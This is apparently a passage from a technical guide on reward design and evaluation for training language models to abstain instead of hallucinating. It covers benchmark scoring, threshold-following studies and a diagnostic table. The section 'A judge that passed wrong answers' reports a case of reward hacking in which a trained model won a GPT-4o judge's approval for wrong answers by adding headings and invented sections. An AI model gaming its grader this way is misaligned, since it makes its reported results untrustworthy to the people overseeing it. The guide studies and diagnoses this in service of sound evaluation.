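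Many designers instead train a model, look at its behaviour, adjust the weights and train again. All eight of the driving teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had worked this way. This risks fitting the weights to the particular algorithm and the length of the trial runs. The final run is usually longer, so problems can appear that the trials were too short to reveal. Knox and colleagues do accept changing a reward when a trained model's behaviour changes the designer's understanding of the task. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly criticises driving research for putting too little emphasis on designing rewards.

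### Measuring the finished model

After training, the designer should report accuracy, hallucination rate and abstention rate separately, each as a share of all questions. Any single score combines these rates using weights that may match those in the training reward, as they did in TruthRL's truthfulness score. A fairer way to compare models is to calculate accuracy minus λ times the hallucination rate for several values of λ and report where the models' ranking changes.

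The benchmark *AA-Omniscience*, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, gives 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one, and 0 for an abstention or a partly correct answer. The net score is the average multiplied by 100, so a model that always abstains scores 0. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, a score of 0 would have placed fourth among 36 models, and the leader, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored only 4.8.

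Scores have risen a lot since then. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 54, Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. Carbon took the lead in late October 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Version 1.1's revised questions don't explain the rise, because they lowered scores by 2 points on average (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

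Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the list, at 68%, but comes third on net score. Judging by their figures, Fable 5.1 answers about 22% of the questions wrongly, while Carbon answers about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly. Fable 5.1 is therefore a better choice than Carbon only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a correct one does good.

AA-Omniscience calculates its published "hallucination rate" by dividing wrong answers by all responses that weren't correct, instead of by all questions. When the benchmark appeared, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, so it was wrong on 81% of the remaining 61%, or about 49% of all questions. The current model with the lowest rate, Gemini 4 Argon at 4%, isn't among the top three on net score. It must answer fewer than half the questions correctly, and it abstains or gives a partial answer on most of the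 rest.

Artificial Analysis also includes the benchmark in its overall ranking of models, where Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. This composite has no fixed break-even. If a model has accuracy a and hallucination rate h, replacing an abstention with a guess raises the weighted sum only when the chance of being right exceeds

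1 / (2(1 − a) + 1 − h)

That is about 58% for Carbon. It would be about 41% for Claude 4.5 Haiku, which had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26% in 2025. The net score's break-even is 50% for every model. Developers can test their own models on a public subset of the questions. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions correlated at 0.991.

All the questions in AA-Omniscience have answers, so a full evaluation also needs unanswerable questions. These should be mixed with answerable questions of the same kind, which Shi and colleagues' factual test lacked. Some of the unanswerable questions should come from outside the training domain, where Zhou and colleagues' model lost nearly all its ability to recognise them.

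### Whether a model follows a stated rule

If the prompt states a penalty or a confidence threshold, the evaluation also has to check that the model's decisions depend on it. Moon's November 2026 study is a good template. It tests 12 checkpoints, one from each of three post-training stages for four fully open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each checkpoint answered 1,000 short factual questions under the 2026 version of Kalai and colleagues' scoring, with a threshold t between 0.5 and 0.99 stated in the prompt.

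At t = 0.75, all 12 checkpoints scored lower than they would have by always abstaining. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made them abstain more, but it barely changed the abstention rate when the prompt included the "I abstain" line and lowered the rate by 5.5 percentage points when it didn't.

Moon also looked for decisions that no consistent policy could produce. If a model declines a question at t = 0.5, it shouldn't answer it at t = 0.9, which requires more confidence. On average, the checkpoints broke this rule on 13.5% of questions, and the worst did so on 40%. But stating a threshold might itself change a model's confidence, so some of these may not be errors.

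In another test, Moon showed each checkpoint its own earlier answer, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the average was 0.037. Poor confidence estimates therefore don't seem to be the only problem, although some models' choices depended about as much on their own assessment of the answer as on the stated probability.

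Moon then fine-tuned OLMo 3 to follow thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at an untrained threshold of 0.3, where it should have answered more. At 0.75 it answered 1%, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised that to at least 93%. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but the same added line made it answer 93% of them. Repeating the final test with a harmless change of wording is therefore a simple way to check how easily the model stops abstaining.

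The measured abstention rate also depends on how abstentions are detected. A language-model grader counted 20% of one reasoning model's replies as abstentions, while a program that looked for an abstention phrase in the first sentence counted 1%. On 240 randomly chosen replies, the grader matched the hand-checked labels 97% of the time and the program 84%.

Moon recommends reporting three results: how often a model abstains, whether its decisions respond to the threshold, and which questions it chooses to answer.

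Larger models may do better. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, researchers at Google DeepMind tested four models, including GPT-4o and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, though not exactly as instructed. The prompt told them to choose an answer, rate their confidence and compare it with the threshold, whereas Moon's main prompt only gave the scoring rule. Boosting the activations that track confidence in Gemma made it abstain less, and suppressing them made it abstain more. One of Moon's additional models, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, scored well above what it would have earned by always abstaining at t = 0.75. Moon's small fine-tuning experiment doesn't show that training can't work, since He and colleagues used reinforcement learning to get a 4-billion-parameter model to respond to stated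 targets.

### A judge that passed wrong answers

An evaluation can miss a fault if it uses the same judge as the training reward. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a case from a project that combined rewards for maths, question answering and abstention. The project trained four base models on four reward mixes each, and one of the 16 runs behaved strangely. That run trained Qwen3-4B on the question-answering reward alone, for which GPT-4o compared each response with a reference answer and scored it 1 or 0.

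The model's score on SimpleQA, a factual test outside its training data, stayed near 5% for about 400 steps, then rose sharply to about 95%. GPT-4o judged this test too. The other 15 runs looked normal, including the three in which Qwen3-4B trained on other rewards or on mixtures.

Su diagnosed the problem in several steps:

- **Search for the reference answer.** On a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, GPT-4o accepted 31.3% of the responses, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer or its main words. Su doesn't explain why 31.3% is so far below the 95% in the training curve.
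- **Repeat the judging.** Five more rounds on the same responses averaged 33.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. Random variation in the judge therefore couldn't explain the high score.
- **Compare the style.** On HotpotQA, the training dataset, 59% of the model's responses had headings and 55% had an invented section called "Key context". No other run exceeded 22% and 13%.
- **Change only the layout.** Su had GPT-4o add headings and bullet points to responses without changing the answers, then judged them again. The untrained model's SimpleQA score rose from 5.3% to 17.3%.

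The last test suggests that the judge favoured structured text whether or not the answer was right. Searching for the reference answers again would make this evidence stronger, because GPT-4o may have added correct facts while rewriting. Su also argues that the trained model had little left to gain from better formatting. Its score did fall slightly in three of the four comparisons, but it rose by 10 points in the fourth, about as much as the other models' scores did.

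Su replaced the judge's long prompt with a five-line one for checking only whether two answers mean the same thing, and hasn't seen the problem since. That is weak evidence for the new prompt, because the old one had failed in only one run out of 16. The evidence for the mixed rewards is also weak. They may have prevented the gaming, or it may have been absent by chance. Searching for the reference answer takes very little compute, so the training program can run the search alongside any judge model and log both rates. If the rates start to diverge, the designer can read the responses on which the two disagree long before the final evaluation.

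### From symptom to cause

Most symptoms have more than one possible cause, so a designer should run a test before changing any weights.

| Symptom | Likely fault in the reward | Test to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| No abstentions | "I don't know" earns no more than a wrong answer, or it fails the format gate | Score a boxed "I don't know" and a boxed wrong answer. If the abstention earns more, check whether the model ever abstained before training. |
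| Only abstentions | The break-even is above the model's accuracy, or abstentions gain too much in groups without a correct answer | Make the model answer everything and compare its accuracy with the break-even. Then check the average advantage of abstentions in groups without a correct answer. |
| Long wrong answers | A wrong answer earns more as it gets longer | Score one wrong answer at several lengths. If the totals are equal, check whether the update divides by length, and repeat a short run without that division. |
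| Perfect format with flat accuracy | Format supplies most of the variation in groups without a correct answer | Calculate the effective weight of format in those groups, then repeat a short run with no format score and a verifier that reads only the answer box. |
| Lists of candidates | The verifier gives credit for word overlap or for a match anywhere in the answer | Score "1494" and "1492 or 1494", then regrade saved responses by exact match and see how far accuracy falls. |
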